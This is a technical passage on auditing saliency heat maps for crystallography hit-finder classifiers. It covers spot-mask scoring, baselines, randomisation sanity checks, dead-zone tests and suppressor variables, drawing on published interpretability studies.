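The auditor can avoid this by scoring whole cells and counting any cell that contains a spot pixel as a spot cell. Spot cells make up 40 of the 256 cells, so the chance score is 15.6%, and the ideal map scores 100%. The table also includes a more realistic map with 45% of its mass in spot cells.

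| Level | Chance | Ideal map's mass share | Realistic map's mass share | Realistic map's enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 0.14% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 2.9 |
| Cells | 15.6% | 100% | 45% | 2.9 |

The enrichment is the same at both levels, which makes it easier to interpret than the mass share. This holds for the raw cells, but if software has already enlarged the map by interpolation, some of the mass will have spread into neighbouring cells.

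The maximum possible enrichment depends on how much of the frame the spots cover. The ideal map reaches 1/0.156 = 6.4 on this frame, but would reach only 1.7 if spots occupied 150 of the 256 cells. To compare frames with different numbers of spots, the auditor can divide the map's improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible. For the realistic map, this gives (45 − 15.6)/(100 − 15.6), or about 35%.

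### Where the spot mask comes from

A simulator provides the cleanest mask, because it calculates where the crystal scatters the X-rays. DiffraNet labels whole frames rather than spots, so an auditor would need to rerun its simulator, nanoBragg, and save the crystal's contribution separately from the background. *DeepFreak* gives an average rate of one frame per second on a 384-core cluster, so 1,000 frames would take about 17 minutes. The auditor must still decide how bright a pixel has to be to belong to a spot. If the cut-off is below the noise, the mask will include spots that nobody could see, and a good map will have a lower IoU because the map leaves them out.

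For real frames, the easiest source of a spot mask is a spot finder tuned to the same run. It may wrongly mark grains in the water ring, and then a network that relies on the ring will be scored as if it had found spots. It may also miss faint spots, most likely in frames where the network outperforms it, such as many of the LN84 hits that DIALS failed to identify. A spot finder also works by contrast, so its mask favours any map that traces contrast.

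Indexing can fill in some of the missing spots. Once software has worked out the lattice and orientation, it can calculate where every spot should fall, including those too faint to find. Many predicted positions will have no visible spot, though, and a small error in the orientation will shift the predictions. If a frame contains two crystals and the software indexes only one, the mask will leave out the other crystal's spots. This method also excludes hits that the software can't index, which are probably harder for the classifier too.

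A person can mark spots that programs overlook, but this is slow, and people disagree about boundaries. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) asked two separate groups of radiologists to outline abnormalities on the same images. The groups agreed most on enlarged hearts, with an average IoU of only 0.720. The agreement between two people marking the same diffraction frames would likewise give an upper limit for the map's score.

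Small position errors matter when a spot is 3 pixels wide. Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, widen their masks by two pixels because masks are often too tight and heat maps tend to be strongest at edges. The same margin turns a 3 × 3 spot into a 7 × 7 square and raises the chance level in the illustration from 0.14% to 0.75%, so the auditor must recalculate the chance level after widening the mask.

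An auditor can score the maps with two masks made in different ways. If the enrichment is 2.9 with a spot finder's mask and 1.2 with a mask of the spot positions predicted by indexing, the next step is to examine the frames where the masks differ.

### A better baseline than uniform chance

Uniform chance assumes that spots are equally likely to appear anywhere in the frame, but Bragg spots usually cluster near the beam centre. Suppose that in every hit, 32 of the 40 spots lie in the central block of 8 × 8 cells, still with one spot per cell. A map that always spreads its mass evenly over the central block, whatever the frame contains, puts 32/64 = 50% of its mass in spot cells. Its enrichment is 3.2, higher than the realistic map's 2.9.

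A better baseline comes from scoring the same map against spot masks from other hit frames:

*R* = *P*(own mask) / average of *P*(other frames' masks)

The central blob scores 50% with every mask, so its *R* is 1. If the realistic map has 45% of its mass in its own frame's spot cells and averages 30% with the other masks, its *R* is 1.5. The auditor can also rank the scores. With 99 other masks, a map that had no information about its own frame would score highest with its own mask only 1% of the time.

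The other masks should come from the same run, so that the detector and beam centre match. They should also contain similar numbers of spots, since a mask with more spot cells captures more of any map. The comparison can still fail when the cells are too coarse. If nearly every central cell contains a spot in every hit, the masks are almost identical, and *R* will be close to 1 even for an ideal map. The auditor then needs a method with finer resolution, such as covering individual spots.

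*Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues, 2021) shows how much a baseline of this kind can change the result. The study used eye-tracking data from five radiologists for 91 chest X-rays. The correlation between where one radiologist looked and the average for the other four was 0.632. A plain outline of the lungs scored 0.637, so raw correlation could not be used to tell a radiologist's gaze from a lung outline.

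They then subtracted from each map's score its correlation with the average gaze over all the X-rays, aligned to the position of the lungs. The radiologists' score fell to 0.028 and the outline's to −0.187. The correction also reversed the ranking of two networks' Grad-CAM maps. The network that scored higher on the raw correlation, with 0.437 against 0.343, scored lower after the correction, with −0.067 against 0.029.

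Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues conclude that heat maps can resemble a radiologist's gaze as closely as another radiologist's gaze does. The corrected correlations of 0.029 and 0.028 support this, but both are barely above zero. Most of the agreement before correction came from looking at the lungs, which every radiologist does on every X-ray.

### Comparing the map with brightness and edges

The auditor can't use masks from other frames to detect a map that merely traces contrast, because each frame's own spots are sharp and bright. The auditor needs comparison maps made without the network. One is the frame's brightness, averaged over the same cells. Another is the output of an edge filter, which measures how much each pixel differs from its neighbours.

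The brightness map and the edge filter can give very different scores. In the illustration, suppose the background has a brightness of 10 everywhere and each spot pixel is 100 units brighter. A spot cell then has a total brightness of 11,140, compared with 10,240 for an empty cell. The brightness map puts only 16.8% of its mass in spot cells, barely more than chance, because the background supplies most of the light. An edge filter ignores the even background, so it would put nearly all its mass in spot cells.

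On a frame this clean, the classifier's map can score only slightly higher than the edge filter, and contrast alone could produce an equally high score. Frames with jet spikes or bright tile borders are a better test because the edge filter marks these along with the spots. If the classifier's map covers the spots and leaves out the spikes, contrast alone doesn't explain the match.

Trivial maps can also be used to check the measure itself. Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, made a map with the value 0.5 everywhere except at two pixels and tested it on 1,000 photographs. It scored about as high as real heat maps on two published measures of map quality.

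### Which frames to score

Randomly chosen maps can look much worse than examples selected for publication. For *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist assessed 50 randomly selected maps from each of three collections of 3D scans. Each scan consists of many slices, and the radiologist judged that only 37 of the 150 Grad-CAM maps highlighted a slice with the lesion and that none pointed to the lesion's core.

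But a random sample of all frames will contain few errors. Nawaz and colleagues' AlexNet rejected only 27 hits in 12,599 simulated frames, so a sample of 100 frames would probably include none of them. The auditor should therefore sample the hits that the classifier kept separately from those it rejected, and report weak hits separately in both samples. If 900 strong hits have an average enrichment of 3 and 100 weak hits have an average of 1, the overall average is 2.8, even though the maps of the weak hits do no better than chance.

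Saporta and colleagues scored most of their maps only on images where the network had correctly detected the abnormality. This is fair for comparing heat-map methods, but it leaves out the errors that matter most in an audit. When they included the errors, overlap tended to increase with the network's confidence (a rank correlation of 0.285). Scores from confident hits may therefore overstate the agreement for borderline ones.

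Frames without a crystal have no spot mask, so these scores cannot be computed for them. If the classifier wrongly keeps such a frame, the auditor can instead measure how much of the map's mass lies on each suspect feature, such as a jet spike or the water ring. Normal chest X-rays pose a similar problem. In Bigolin Lanfredi and colleagues' study, the corrected correlation between Grad-CAM and gaze was 0.045 for 74 abnormal X-rays but −0.047 for 17 normal ones. Agreement among the radiologists fell slightly more, from 0.048 to −0.056.

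Results should also be reported separately for each run. Frames from one run share a sample, a jet and a detector, so 1,000 frames from five runs contain much less information than 1,000 independent frames would. For example, five runs of 200 frames might have average enrichments of 1.9, 2.2, 2.9, 3.4 and 4.1, with an overall average of 2.9. If the standard deviation across all the frames is 1.5, treating them as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of 2.8 to 3.0. An interval based on the five run averages is 1.8 to 4.0, which is a much better guide to what might happen in the next run.

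Agreement can disappear when the data come from another source. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* compared maps with the parts of the optic disc that doctors examine for glaucoma. For glaucoma images from the team's own dataset, most maps highlighted the upper and lower sectors, as medical criteria suggest. The pattern disappeared on images from other sources, even where the networks' accuracy fell only slightly.

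### Summarising many maps

An overlap score for the spots does not show where the rest of the map's mass went. Hinns and Martens address this with Segment Attribution Tables, which divide each image into named regions and average the heat map within each one. For region *k*, with mask *M*ₖ and signed map values *a*ᵢ, the entry is

*ā*ₖ = |Σᵢ∈*M*ₖ *a*ᵢ| / |*M*ₖ|

The program then ranks the regions within each image and averages the values or ranks over many images. For diffraction frames, the regions could be the spots, the water ring, the tile borders, jet spikes and the remaining background.

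To test the method, Hinns and Martens trained networks to tell horses from zebras and put a watermark in a random corner of some of the zebra pictures. The tables clearly showed the watermark's influence once about 15% of the zebra training pictures had one. Accuracy on pictures without watermarks stayed fairly stable until that share passed 25%. A table could therefore reveal a shortcut before it affects the test score much. But the team had already put "watermark" on the list of regions, and every test picture had one. An auditor who didn't suspect jet spikes would have no row for them, and few frames in a random sample might contain them.

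The average per pixel favours small regions. In the earlier example with 200 spot pixels and 50,000 ring pixels, the spots would rank first by average and the ring by total. Hinns and Martens record both measures, and an audit of small spots should report both. Positive and negative values within a region can also cancel, so the table may understate the effect of a ring that raises the score in some places and lowers it in others.

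Hinns and Martens caution that a single value means little, because it depends on the heat-map method, the data and the model. They compare values between regions, or between two networks that process the same images. For example, they trained one network on pictures in which each action had a typical setting, such as climbing on a rock wall, and another on a more varied set. The second network's maps gave more weight to the person for all three actions they compared. An auditor could compare a hit finder trained on one run with another trained on several in the same way.

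### Evidence from images with known regions

Saporta and colleagues ran the most detailed localisation benchmark, using chest X-rays. They tested seven heat-map methods on ten conditions, with one group of radiologists defining the correct regions and another serving as the human benchmark. Grad-CAM did best overall, but its average IoU was 24% below the human benchmark in the version published in 2022, according to Ridley's *Solving the 'black box'*, and 26.6% below it in the preprint. The preprint also gives a pointing-game result, in which Grad-CAM did 29.4% worse than the radiologists.

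Results varied widely around this average. Grad-CAM had a higher IoU than the radiologists for two conditions, but for lung lesions its IoU was 76.2% lower than theirs. For support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, the network's AUC was 0.969, yet the pointing game succeeded on only 35.7% of images and the average IoU was 0.163. A classifier can evidently perform very well even when most of its heat maps peak outside the annotated region.

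Overlap was worse for small and irregular regions. When an abnormality appeared in several places, the maps often merged them into one large area, and the gap widened between Grad-CAM and the radiologists in the pointing game. Bragg spots are far smaller and more numerous than the abnormalities in these X-rays, so Grad-CAM will probably do worse on them at the pixel level, although their compact shape should help.

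In *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2021) evaluated maps on two public radiology datasets and treated localisation as one of four requirements for a trustworthy map. They recommend using a detection or segmentation model if the user wants to know the location. For crystallography, that means locating spots with a spot finder or a network trained on individual spots, and using heat maps only to investigate the classifier.

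In all these X-ray studies, the marked region shows where the abnormality is, which may not be where the network found its evidence. Geoscientists have tried to close this gap with artificial data. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, generated a climate prediction problem from an additive function, of the form

*F*(*x*) = *C*₁(*x*₁) + *C*₂(*x*₂) + … + *C*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

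Each input affects the function's output only through its own term, so its true contribution is known in advance. A network was trained on the function, and its heat maps were compared with these contributions.

*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) extends the idea to images of circles and squares. Pixels in circles count towards one class and pixels in squares count against it, so the test covers a map's signs as well as its positions. According to the paper, some mismatch will always remain because the trained network only approximates the function that generated the labels.

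Domeniconi and colleagues placed small coloured shapes on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes of shape had the same distribution of backgrounds, so the background could not predict the class. The networks reached about 99% accuracy on new backgrounds, and the team could reasonably treat the shape's pixels as the correct explanation. DiffraNet does not meet this condition because overall brightness helps to predict its classes. A diffraction version would need simulated hits and misses with the same range of pulse brightness and background scattering. Even then, requiring an exact match with the mask would be too strict, because a network might legitimately use pixels just outside a spot to judge whether the spot stands out.

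### Interpreting high and low scores

Saporta and colleagues point out that when overlap is poor, the network may be using the wrong region and the map may be showing this correctly, or the network may be using the right region and the map may be wrong. Both could also be at fault. The overlap score does not distinguish between these cases, so an auditor who always blamed the network would sometimes reject a sound one.

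A high score is also ambiguous, because a heat-map method that merely traces sharp detail would beat the masks from other frames and score well in every run, even if the hit finder relied on the water ring. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) makes a related distinction between the pointing game, which tests whether a map agrees with the person who marked the image, and changing the pixels that the map highlights, which tests whether they matter to the classifier. An auditor therefore needs separate evidence that the map is faithful before treating good overlap as evidence about the network.

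The frames with the lowest scores are worth inspecting even when the average is high. *Ablation Path Saliency* (2022) notes that maps highlighting areas outside the marked region may be the most informative, because they can indicate that the classifier is using something unexpected, such as the background. If a hit finder's low-scoring maps repeatedly highlight the same tile border, the auditor can test whether the classifier is using that border as a shortcut.

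## Checking that the map reflects the model

Bragg spots are usually the brightest and sharpest structures in a frame, so a heat-map method can highlight them even when the network has learned nothing about them. The auditor has to rule this out before using a map to judge a hit finder.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues show how the problem arises in a single-layer network. The network slides one 3 × 3 grid of weights across the image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. A pixel's gradient is the sum of the weights applied to it at grid positions where the result is positive. In an even background, all positions give the same result, so every pixel has the same gradient. At an edge, some results are set to zero, which removes their weights from the sum and changes the gradient.

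For example, take the untrained weights −1, 3 and −1 and a single row of pixels with a brightness of 10, except for one spot pixel with a brightness of 100. Centred on the background, the weights give −10 + 30 − 10 = 10. Centred on the spot, they give −10 + 300 − 10 = 280. Centred on either of its neighbours, they give −10 + 30 − 100 = −80, which is set to zero because it is negative. The gradients of the summed outputs, from the spot outwards, are then 3, −2, 2, and 1 for the rest of the row. A map of absolute gradients therefore highlights the spot and two pixels on each side of it, even though the weights are untrained.

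Gradient × input follows bright structure even more closely. Suppose a spot pixel has a brightness of 2,000, the background has a brightness of 10, and the gradients are random numbers of similar size. The map's value at the spot will typically be 200 times its value elsewhere. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied a fixed image by random numbers and found that the image's structure dominated the result, especially when the image was sparse.

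### Randomising the weights or the labels

Adebayo and colleagues propose two tests. In the first, the tester replaces the output layer's weights with random numbers and recomputes the map, then repeats this for each layer below until no learned weights remain. If the map hardly changes, it can't be showing what the network learned. They ran this test in 17 stages on Inception v3, a network that classifies photographs. They also ran it on smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and clothing.

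The second test shuffles the training labels, so the network can fit them only by memorising the training images. Adebayo and colleagues trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of these images, and its accuracy on new images was no better than chance. If a heat map looks the same for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, it doesn't explain how the image relates to its label.

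They compared maps by eye and with several measures, including rank correlation and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two images patch by patch.

| Method | After randomising the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | Changes | Changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changes, although SSIM stays high | Changes and becomes more fragmented |
| Gradient × input and integrated gradients | The object's outline remains, but the signs are scrambled | The outline remains, but many signs change |
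| Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM | No change | Guided backpropagation changes, but still marks most of a digit |

These results weaken some of the published evidence on hit finders. The studies by Klaudel and by Nawaz and colleagues both used guided Grad-CAM, which failed the weight test on every network that Adebayo and colleagues tried. Those networks processed photographs and images of digits and clothing, so the result may not apply exactly to diffraction frames. Still, the fine detail in a guided Grad-CAM map shouldn't count as evidence about a hit finder until someone has run the weight test on that hit finder.

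Grad-CAM passed, but its SSIM scores on Inception v3 were near the top, close to those of the two methods that failed.

The result for integrated gradients depends on whether the tester keeps the signs. With absolute values, the maps before and after randomisation looked alike and their ranks were correlated. With signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. An auditor who displays only absolute values therefore discards the signs, the part of the map that depended most on training. Adebayo and colleagues also found that the outline persisted most clearly in images of digits, where the background is zero. In this respect, a diffraction frame with a few spots on an evened-out background is more like an image of a digit than a photograph.

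### Objections to the tests

A heat map may change little when the network is randomised because of the images rather than the method. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only object in its image. A random network may respond to the digit because nothing else is there, while a trained network responds to it because the digit determines the label. Both maps would then correctly show the digit, so their similarity would not be evidence against the method.

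They therefore designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halves. In another, each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle, and they trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the shape. They also paired photographs, such as an espresso with a baboon, and labeled each pair by only one of them. In all three tasks, guided backpropagation gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks. With the paired photographs, the trained network's map marked the espresso, while the random network's marked both pictures.

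Yona and Greenfeld present example maps for two methods, so their evidence doesn't show how often guided backpropagation would succeed. It does show that one failed test is not enough to reject a method for every task. They also conclude that if both methods pass once the task is well designed, the test may be too easy to help choose between them.

A hit with spots on an even background has the same weakness as a test image that a digit has. A better test frame would contain both spots and a jet spike. The auditor could train one copy of the network to recognise hits and another to recognise spikes, then compute a map from each copy for the same frame. If the method reflects the network, the highlighting should move from the spots in the first map to the spike in the second.

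Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, object to the way the test measures change. For two maps *A* and *B*, SSIM includes the factor

(2*σ*_AB + *C*) / (*σ*_A² + *σ*_B² + *C*)

where *σ*_AB is the covariance of the maps within a patch, *σ*_A² and *σ*_B² are their variances, and *C* is a small constant. If both maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the factor. A method that returned fresh noise every time would therefore get an almost perfect score, although its maps would contain no information about the network. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may help to explain why gradient maps do so well.

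Their other objection is that randomizing the top layers leaves much of the network unchanged. The lower layers still produce strong responses in some places and weak ones in others, and a random layer above them tends to pass this pattern on. Binder and colleagues prove a version of this for a single unit with random weights. If one group of inputs is at least ten times as strong as another group of the same size, and its total contribution is positive, the chance that the weaker group contributes more is at most 3%. With a hundred times as many weak inputs as strong ones, the limit rises to 25%. Bragg spots are strong but few, so they would be closer to the second case.

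Networks with skip connections, which copy a layer's input past the layer, change even less. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of ResNet-34, its scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should also change little. ResNet-101, which Nawaz and colleagues used, also has skip connections.

Binder and colleagues reasonably conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a map at all, but that it shouldn't be used to rank methods that pass. Their argument about the lower layers doesn't apply once every layer has random weights, and guided backpropagation's maps remained unchanged even then. That part of the original result therefore still holds, although Yona and Greenfeld's explanation could account for it.

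### Revised randomisation tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) revise the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Their smooth version adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages the resulting maps before comparing the trained and randomised networks. They recommend 50 copies, because results changed little beyond that number. The smooth version also randomises the lowest layers first, so that trained lower layers can't keep passing the same pattern to the layers above.

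Averaging made gradient methods look worse, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument about noise, but barely affected guided backpropagation. The largest difference in SSIM between methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. On these figures, noise explains some but not most of the original differences between methods.

The efficient version drops the comparison of two maps. It sorts each map's values into bins, calculates the share *p*_b of values in each bin, and measures the entropy

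*ξ* = −Σ_b *p*_b log *p*_b

The entropy is low when nearly all values fall in one bin and high when they spread over many. The score is the relative rise in entropy after randomising the whole network:

*q* = (*ξ*_random − *ξ*_trained) / *ξ*_trained

Suppose the trained network's map has 97% of its values in one bin and 1% in each of three others, which gives an entropy of 0.17. If the random network's map has 70% in one bin and 10% in each of the others, its entropy is 0.94 and *q* is 4.6. A positive *q* means the map became less orderly when the network lost what it had learned.

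This score ignores where the highlighting lies. If randomisation moved the highlighting from the Bragg spots to the water ring without changing any of the values, *q* would be zero, as it would for an unchanged map. Its denominator is the trained map's entropy, which can be very small for a map with a few highlighted spots, so modest changes can produce large scores. For diffraction frames, an auditor should report *q* alongside a measure of the highlighting's position.

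### A network that cannot use part of the image

A map can depend on the model's weights and still highlight parts of the image that have no effect on the output. Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) tested for this in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls* with a network that could not use the bottom of its input.

They modified VGG16, a standard photograph classifier, so that its last convolutional layer produced feature maps of 14 × 14 cells. In the fully connected layer that follows, they fixed the weights for the bottom nine rows of cells at zero throughout training. Traced back through the layers, the remaining five rows draw on all but 54 of the photograph's 224 pixel rows. Those 54 rows, 24% of the image, form a "dead zone" that cannot affect the output.

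The network still had the correct category among its top five predictions for 87.0% of validation photographs, compared with 90.4% for the same design without the mask.

They then made two collections of 100 images. Each image has an animal in the dead zone and another of the same kind above it. For STACK-MIX, they joined the upper part of one photograph to the bottom strip of another. This leaves a visible seam, so for STACK-GEN they used an image generator to draw one animal stacked on another and cropped the results to fit the dead zone.

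Their score compares the map's values in the dead zone with its values overall:

*μ* = ‖map in the dead zone‖ / ‖whole map‖

The bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared values. A correct map scores zero. The table shows the scores multiplied by 100.

| Method | How it weights each feature map | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM | Each cell by its own gradient | 0.0 | 0.0 |
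| ScoreCAM | By the score when the map masks the image | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| AblationCAM | By the fall in the score when the map is removed | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| Grad-CAM | By the average gradient | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| XGradCAM | By gradients averaged in proportion to activity | 23.8 | 22.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | By positive gradients, adjusted with higher derivatives | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Opti-CAM | By searching for weights that maximise the score | 32.7 | 32.0 |
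| EigenCAM | By the main pattern of activity, without gradients | 51.7 | 55.8 |

These scores are based on squared values, so Grad-CAM's 22.7 means that about 5% of the map's squared total fell in the dead zone, not 22.7% of its total value. A completely even map would score 49 (100 times the square root of 0.24), so Grad-CAM did much better than an even map and EigenCAM did slightly worse. But the correct score is zero, and seven of the eight methods highlighted animals that could not have influenced the result.

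All seven methods give each feature map a single weight, which applies to cells the network doesn't use as well as cells it does. The worked example with spots and a water ring in "Producing the heat map" shows the same flaw. HiResCAM avoids it because the gradients of the masked cells are zero.

HiResCAM has a different flaw. Its maps were blank over the bottom 61% of the image, although only the bottom 24% had no influence. Pixels in the rest of the blank area could still affect the output, because the upper cells take input from wide regions of the image. So a blank area in a HiResCAM map is poor evidence that the network ignored the pixels there. The 2025 version, *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls (Extended Abstract)*, repeats the scores but omits this warning.

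Taimeskhanov and colleagues also prove that the error occurs before training. They consider a network with one convolutional layer of *V* filters, followed by ReLU, pooling and one fully connected layer. The weights for the lower half are zero, and the others are random with standard deviation *τ*. For more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value of a cell is at least

[(*V* − 20)/√*V*] × √(*h*′*w*′/16π) × [*τ*²/(*hw*)] × ‖*m*‖

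where *h* × *w* is the size of the feature maps before pooling, *h*′ × *w*′ is their size afterwards, and *m* is the patch of the image below the cell. The formula applies to both halves of the image. Grad-CAM adds up many random contributions, and its final ReLU removes the negative totals, so the average is positive wherever the image is not black.

The last factor matters most for Bragg spots. The bound is proportional to ‖*m*‖, so it is nine times higher for a patch with a uniform brightness of 0.9 than for one with a uniform brightness of 0.1. In this network, a spot in the unused half would tend to stand out from its background just as a spot in the used half would.

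The proof covers a single fully connected layer with random weights. Training could in principle remove the effect, but the experiment shows that it didn't in a realistic network. The risk is greatest in designs that give each position its own weights, such as AlexNet and the network of Ke and colleagues. An ordinary ResNet avoids the problem by averaging each final feature map.

### When methods and metrics disagree

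Published comparisons of heat-map methods contradict each other, so an auditor can't rely on them to choose a method that avoids these problems. Binder and colleagues replaced the 30 highest-rated patches in each of 1,000 photographs with blurred copies and measured how far the network's confidence fell. In this test, guided backpropagation clearly outperformed plain gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients, although it does badly in the randomisation test.

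The two tests make different assumptions. Randomisation assumes that a good map changes when the weights do, although parts of the network's behaviour may stay the same. Covering patches assumes that the network responds to a blurred patch as it would to missing evidence, although the blurring may itself make the patch look unusual. Measuring overlap with a spot mask assumes that the network uses the marked pixels. A heat-map method can pass one test and fail another, so a paper that describes its heat maps as validated should name the test.

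Even a single kind of test can give unstable results. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, found that researchers calculate measures of faithfulness inconsistently and that these differences can strongly affect the result. They also tested the measures with methods psychologists use to check whether a questionnaire gives consistent answers, and found that the measures could be unreliable for individual maps. This makes rankings of heat-map methods hard to trust.

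In *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers*, Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns (2025) report experiments across methods and metrics. They argue that current evaluations don't compare heat maps fairly or meaningfully, because each relies on implicit assumptions. They also conclude that the maps contain too little information to explain a network's accuracy, the relationships between its classes or the effect of modifying an image. This last limitation is a serious problem for an audit, since the auditor mainly wants to know what the classifier would do if the spots or the background changed.

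Two methods can give different maps for a single frame without either being wrong, because they may measure different things, as gradient maps and integrated gradients do for the toy hit finder in "Producing the heat map". But if Grad-CAM and occlusion give conflicting results on whether the water ring raised the score, at least one of them is misleading on a point that matters to the audit.

### Two limits from theory

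Even a method that passed every test above would still have limits. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) considers methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients. Completeness means that a map's values add up to the difference between the image's score and a baseline's score. Linearity means that the map for the sum of two models is the sum of their maps.

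For example, suppose the hit score depends only on *r*, the strength of the water ring, which is 0 in the baseline and 1 in the frame. In one model, the score rises steadily from 0 to 3. In another, it rises from 0 to 6 at *r* = 0.5 and then falls to 3. Integrated gradients assigns the ring a value of 3 in both models, because that is the total change in the score. But strengthening the ring slightly beyond its level in the frame would raise the score in the first model and lower it in the second.

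Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is general. If the class of possible models is rich enough, no rule for interpreting a complete and linear map can be guaranteed to beat random guessing about how the model behaves near the image. The theorem concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that the maps of any particular hit finder are wrong. It also doesn't cover plain gradient maps, whose values need not add up to the difference in scores, or purely linear models, which respond to a given change in the same way for every image. Ke and colleagues' network is linear only from its last feature maps to the score, so the exception for linear models doesn't apply to it.

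They suggest stating the question precisely and running the model on inputs changed to test it. In the example, computing the score at *r* = 1 and *r* = 1.1 would answer the question.

The other limit is that a variable can be important to a model's predictions without being related to the label. Such a variable, called a suppressor, improves predictions by cancelling noise in another variable. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014) described the consequences for brain imaging in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*.

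Consider two neighbouring pixels. A Bragg spot, if there is one, falls on pixel 1, while pixel 2 records only background:

*x*₁ = *s* + *b*

*x*₂ = *b*

The spot's brightness *s* is 10 in a hit and 0 in a miss. The background *b* averages 100, varies between frames with a standard deviation of 20, and is unrelated to the label. If half the frames are hits and *b* follows a Gaussian distribution, the best threshold on pixel 1 alone classifies only 60% of frames correctly. Pixel 2 alone does no better than chance. But subtracting one from the other leaves exactly *s*, so the classifier

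*f* = *x*₁ − *x*₂ − 5

is always right. Its weights are 1 and −1, and a gradient map marks both pixels equally. With *b* = 100, gradient × input gives them 110 and −100 in a hit.

The map is faithful because the classifier does use pixel 2. This doesn't show that pixel 2 contains part of the crystal's signal, or that the classifier is using a shortcut. The sensitive pixels that Ke and colleagues found around the spots may have the same role as pixel 2. The example also affects how an auditor should edit frames, because brightening the whole background leaves *f* unchanged, while brightening pixel 2 alone lowers it.

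The perfect cancellation is a simplification. If pixel 2 also has its own noise, with a standard deviation of 10, its best weight changes from −1 to −0.8, which is still large, and the accuracy falls to 71%. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) analysed a similar two-variable problem in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* and found that most of the popular methods they studied give the suppressor some importance.

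For linear models, Haufe and colleagues propose measuring how each variable covaries with the model's output. In the example, this gives zero for pixel 2, as they intended. But a feature can covary with the output even if the model ignores it. In LG36, a crystal carried by the jet normally comes with a water ring, so the ring's strength would covary with the output of a perfect hit finder. An auditor needs covariance to find out what accompanies the classifier's decisions, but must examine the weights or intervene to learn what it uses.

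### A procedure for a hit finder

The auditor can combine these tests into four checks, using the same frames, colour scale and signed values throughout. Some frames should contain jet spikes or bright tile borders as well as spots.

1. *Randomise the weights.* Make 20 copies of the network with random weights in every layer and score their maps against the spot masks. Suppose the trained network's map has an enrichment of 2.9. If the random copies score between 2.5 and 3.1, that figure is no evidence that the network learned to use spots. If they score between 0.9 and 1.4, the match depends on training. A map that didn't depend on training would beat all 20 copies only about once in 21 attempts.

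2. *Build a masked twin.* Train another network of the same design that cannot use the lower half of the detector, then check whether its maps highlight spots there.

3. *Compare two unrelated methods.* Occlusion and HiResCAM are a suitable pair for Ke and colleagues' network. Grad-CAM and guided Grad-CAM are not, because one is a factor in the other, and neither are gradient × input and the common version of LRP, which are nearly identical in many networks. The auditor should average both maps over the same regions before comparing them. It also helps to measure how well the methods agree on the random copies, since two methods that both follow contrast will agree on any network.

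4. *Repeat over training seeds.* Train the network and its masked twin five times from different random starting weights, and repeat the first three checks for each. If the maps differ, compare the networks' outputs on edited frames as well, because networks with the same accuracy may have learned to use different features.

For the masked twin, the mask has to come after the last feature maps. If the auditor blanked the lower half of the input instead, the feature maps would contain almost nothing there, and Grad-CAM would pass the test too easily. In Ke and colleagues' network, the final feature maps have three rows of cells, and the auditor can mask the lower two by fixing their final weights at zero. The top row depends on at most the top 341 of the input's 720 rows, so at least the bottom 379 rows (53%) cannot affect the score. In a ResNet, the auditor can average only the upper cells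 of each final feature map.

To confirm that the mask works, the auditor can replace the unused rows of the processed input with those from another frame and check that the score stays exactly the same. The test statistic is then the average map value at spots in the unused area, divided by the average at spots in the area that the network can use. A ratio of 0 is correct, and a ratio of 1 means that spots that can't affect the score have the same average map value as spots that can. HiResCAM maps are 0 in the masked cells by construction, so for this method the auditor should also check how much of the usable area the map leaves blank.

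The auditor should stop using the map as evidence about the hit finder if any of these results occurs:

- The random copies' maps match the spots about as well as the trained network's map.
- The masked twin's map gives unused spots more than a small fraction of the value it gives to usable ones. A limit of 10% would be reasonable, but the auditor should set it before seeing the results.
- The two methods disagree about the sign or rank of a region on which the audit's conclusion depends, such as the water ring.
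- The maps change between training seeds while the networks respond to edited frames in the same way.

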